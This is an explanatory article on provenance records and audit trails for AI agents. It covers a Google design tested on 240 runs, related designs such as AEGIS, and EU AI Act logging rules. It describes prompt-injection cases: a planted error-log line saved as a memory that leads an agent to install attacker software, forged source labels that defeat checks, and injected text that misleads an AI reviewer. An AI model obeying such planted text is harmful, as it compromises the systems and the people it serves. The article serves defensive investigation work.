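| The harness assembles a prompt | Fingerprints of the rule files, tool descriptions and memories it loads |
| It shortens a long conversation | Which of the user's rules survived, and where the full text is |
| The agent saves a memory | The pieces it came from, and any check on them |
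| The harness merges memories | Their sources, and which older entries it replaced |
| The agent acts | The exact action, the inputs behind it, and the approval it used |
| The harness undoes an action | Which versions of the files, conversation and memory it restored |
| The agent delegates a task | The data and permissions that the second agent received |

Suppose an operations agent reads a planted explanation in an error log on Monday and saves it as a memory. On Thursday, in a new session, it recalls the memory and installs the attacker's software. A log of Thursday's tool calls would show the installation command but not where the idea came from. With the full set of records, an investigator can trace the command back to the memory, and the memory back to the error line.

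The labels matter because agents easily lose track of sources. The paper cites tests of "authority collapse", in which a system merges its memories and keeps a claim but drops the limits on how far to trust it. A rumour from a log could then look like established fact. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

Attackers can also forge the labels if the harness reads them from the text. In another study the paper cites, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to match each tool result to a call the harness had actually made.

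Other designs record less, including the Agent Flight Recorder and AEGIS, which the paper describes as centred on tool calls. The Agent Flight Recorder chains the agent's actions together and can publish fingerprints on a public ledger. On artificial data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries. AEGIS also holds risky calls until a person approves them, and signs a record of each decision.

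Zhang and colleagues recommend monitoring the text that an agent retrieves, along with its source and its position in the prompt. This would help an investigator see what misled the agent, but it also copies the injected text into the audit trail, where it could mislead another model reviewing the incident for a company. The eight-part design from Google researchers keeps most full texts in a separate store with restricted access and puts only fingerprints and pointers in the trail. An AI reviewer that opens the full text would still be exposed to the injected text.

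### Results on 240 test runs

The Google researchers built their design as a small Python program and tried it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were clean. The other 120 each contained a deliberate fault, such as planted text with a fake source label, a lost user rule, or an old approval that the agent used again. They compared the new records with a common tracing format and with a plain log of tool calls:

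| Records available | Faults detected (of 120) | False alarms (of 120 clean runs) | Faults traced to the right step (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tracing format | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| New records, fixed checks only | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| New records, with a model's checks added | 118 | 0 | 118 |

When the researchers removed the links between inputs and outputs, the program traced only 58 faults to the right step. Those links seem to be the most valuable part of the record. A typical record took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write, not counting any checks by a model, and used about 500 bytes of storage.

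The comparison favours the new design because the researchers chose faults that its records can capture and the older formats mostly leave out. They say tests on live agents in production are still needed. Their list of faults doesn't include a false explanation with a correct source label, like AIOpsDoom's. The records would show an investigator which log line the explanation came from, but no check would flag it as false.

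The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the harness and that the company running it doesn't rewrite the records. Crosby and Wallach's outside auditors could catch a company that rewrote the records later, but not a harness that had recorded the wrong thing. Attackers may also find a route that the harness doesn't log, which the researchers list as an open problem.

### What the EU AI Act requires

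The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Many of the operations and coding agents in the cases above would probably fall outside this group, but an agent that helps run critical infrastructure might not.

Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* says the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.
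- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.
- Article 26 gives deployers, the organisations that use the systems, the same minimum. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that they must ensure competent human oversight.

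None of these duties applies yet, because an EU amendment postponed them. The amendment, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act began to apply. The logging duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products covered by other EU safety laws.

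Six months may be too short for an agent with a long memory. The Google researchers recommend keeping the source of a memory for as long as the memory itself, because an investigator otherwise can't trace a later action back to that source. The Act allows this, since six months is only the minimum.

The three articles deal much more with keeping logs than with whether their contents are true. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or signatures. It prescribes specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the input that led to a match and identify the people who verified the result. The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises Article 26 as requiring deployers who control the input data to ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative, but a forged error report could meet both conditions.

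Article 15 is more relevant because it requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, including through inputs designed to make a model fail. That plausibly covers planted log text, but the article doesn't require anyone to verify each record. The same amendment postponed this requirement.

Technical standards could specify details such as which events to log and how to protect the logs. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard that gives companies a presumption of compliance, and it covers quality management. The others are still in development, so companies that build audit trails now have to decide for themselves how to record where an agent's information came from.
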